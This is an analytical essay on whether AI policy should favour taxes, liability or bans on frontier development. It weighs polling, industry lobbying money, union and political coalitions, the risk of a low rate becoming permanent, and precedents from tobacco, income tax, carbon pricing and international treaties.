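Many people who prefer a ban to doing nothing evidently like something between the two even more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September poll, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A tax or a liability law could be that middle option, but voters might like it less than safety rules.

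Support for a tax depends on how the government would spend the money. In a July poll by the progressive group Data for Progress, 74 percent of voters supported taxing AI companies to retrain displaced workers, but only 59 percent supported taxing them to fund a universal basic income.

The sponsor's name also affects support. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund when the question attributed the plan to "a Senator", and 64 percent when it named Sanders. Respondents could not answer "not sure", which raises the share recorded as supporters. Clark and colleagues did offer that option when they asked 2,187 people in March about a national ban on data centers, and 45 percent chose it, while 35 percent supported the ban and 20 percent opposed it. The two polls therefore don't show that the stock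 transfer is nearly twice as popular as the ban.

Fewer polls ask about liability. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 59 percent said people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold AI companies liable, while 20 percent wanted Congress to protect the companies. But the question described the protection as covering AI that helps someone build a chemical weapon, which few people would want to excuse. It also didn't ask whether a careful developer should pay, so the result is little evidence of how much support strict liability has.

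### Industry money

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It entered 2026 with $70 million, according to an advocacy project's figures reported by Common Dreams. It spent over $1 million on each of several congressional candidates, including Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his Illinois primary. Groups led by tech employees who want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

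No published figures show how much of the industry's money is spent opposing taxes, liability or bans. The $70 million is less than 2 percent of what Casar's 3 percent charge could cost OpenAI and Anthropic in one year, so the industry could justify spending much more to defeat even a weak tax.

Some AI executives support taxes that would share out AI's profits. Roll Call reports that Dario Amodei, who has suggested a 3 percent tax on AI revenue, warned billionaires in January that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob." OpenAI has revived chief executive Sam Altman's idea for a fund that would give the public a share of the gains from owning AI. Neither plan would slow frontier development much. Leaders of frontier companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but calling for a slowdown is different from supporting a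 large tax on their own research.

### Allies who want the money

A tax can win support from people who don't think about catastrophic risk. Casar's bill has the backing of AFSCME, a large union of public employees, whose members could benefit from the jobs it would fund. A ban on large training runs would give such groups no money. A few Republicans are also interested in taxes. Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad."

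But these allies may want a tax that does little to slow frontier AI. A union worried about layoffs has reason to support a tax on the AI that companies use at work, but little reason to support one on research. If the coalition later had to choose between a higher rate and steady revenue, many of its members would probably prefer the revenue.

That preference can also shape how a government treats the industry. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered the tobacco company Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over its "light" cigarettes. The company warned that the bond could prevent it from making its next payment to the states under a 1998 settlement. Dozens of states asked the court to lower the bond, although they had earlier sued the company. A government that depended on AI taxes might similarly side with a developer facing bankruptcy from a liability verdict.

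### Starting with a low rate

Supporters of a weak tax hope that lawmakers will raise it later. The top federal income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, because Congress needed money for the First World War and already had a way to collect it. An AI disaster could create similar pressure. A government that already collected a compute tax would know how much computing each company used and could raise the rate quickly. It could also use those records to enforce a cap. Faivre and Cen suggest spending some of the revenue on AI oversight, which would pay for the staff needed.

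Without a crisis, a low rate can last for decades. The federal gasoline tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has since cut its real value by more than half. A fixed charge per computing operation would lose its effect much faster as algorithms improved.

A low tax could also replace a stronger measure. Virginia's electricity tax was part of a deal that kept a much larger tax break. Voters may accept such deals. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) surveyed 2,202 registered voters in July for an advocacy group. It found that 58 percent would let a data center go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own electrical infrastructure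 and passed a public review, while 24 percent would still stop it.

Having AI companies pay for power lines is a reasonable trade for people who worry about their electricity bills, because the payment removes the harm. But it does nothing about a model that escapes human control. Politicians could still present a small AI tax as an answer to both concerns, which would make it harder to get attention for a ban or a high tax. Whether a weak tax leads to stronger measures or replaces them probably depends on whether its supporters keep campaigning after it passes. A law that raised the rate automatically each year would depend less on continued campaigning.

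### Visible and hidden costs

Voters notice a tax more easily than they notice the losses from a ban. If developers passed on all of a 3 percent tax, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 60 cents. A much higher tax could provoke the kind of anger that ended Canada's consumer carbon charge. Customers would probably lose more from a ban on new frontier models, but they wouldn't see some of those losses, such as a medicine that a banned model would have helped to discover.

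Economists often see the loss of beneficial uses of computing as the main argument against a ban. A compute tax has the same problem on a smaller scale. The economist Pascual Restrepo warned that it would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Under a tax, the most profitable of these uses would continue. Under a ban on new data centers, they would compete for existing chips. This would also raise the price of computing, but the extra money would go to companies that have already built data centers rather than to the government.

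Bans are easier to check than taxes. An inspector can see whether anyone is building a data center, while a tax office has to know how much computing took place and what it was for. A ban on large training runs is harder to verify than a construction ban, but inspectors only need to know whether a run exceeded the limit. Cheating is a bigger problem for a ban, though, because one hidden training run could defeat its purpose, while a small amount of cheating on a tax matters little.

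### Agreeing with other countries

Restrepo, like Senator Mike Rounds, worries that an American tax would push AI development abroad. A ban has the same problem, and neither policy can delay the frontier by more than America's lead over other countries. A moderate tax gives companies less reason to leave than a ban, and research that stays in the country is easier for the government to watch.

Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that countries could agree on a common carbon price more easily than on emissions caps. A price is one number that applies to everybody, and each country keeps the money it collects. Caps require a separate limit for each country, and every government wants a generous one. By the same argument, a common compute tax would be easier to agree on than national compute quotas. But the argument doesn't show that a tax would be easier to agree on than a worldwide ban on training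 runs above a certain size, since the ban also sets a single limit for everybody.

A tax shared by several countries is also easy to undermine. A government could collect $1 billion from its leading developer and return it as cheap electricity or research grants. The other countries would then have to check that government's subsidies as well as its taxes, a problem they would avoid with a ban because it collects no money to return.

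Past international agreements give little reason to think a tax would be easier to pass than a ban. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits. The United States later refused to let the rules apply fully to its companies, and in January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt those companies from the main parts. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. That ban was unusually easy to accept because companies could make substitutes at a reasonable cost. A more capable AI model has no such substitute, so a global ban on training one would be much harder to negotiate.
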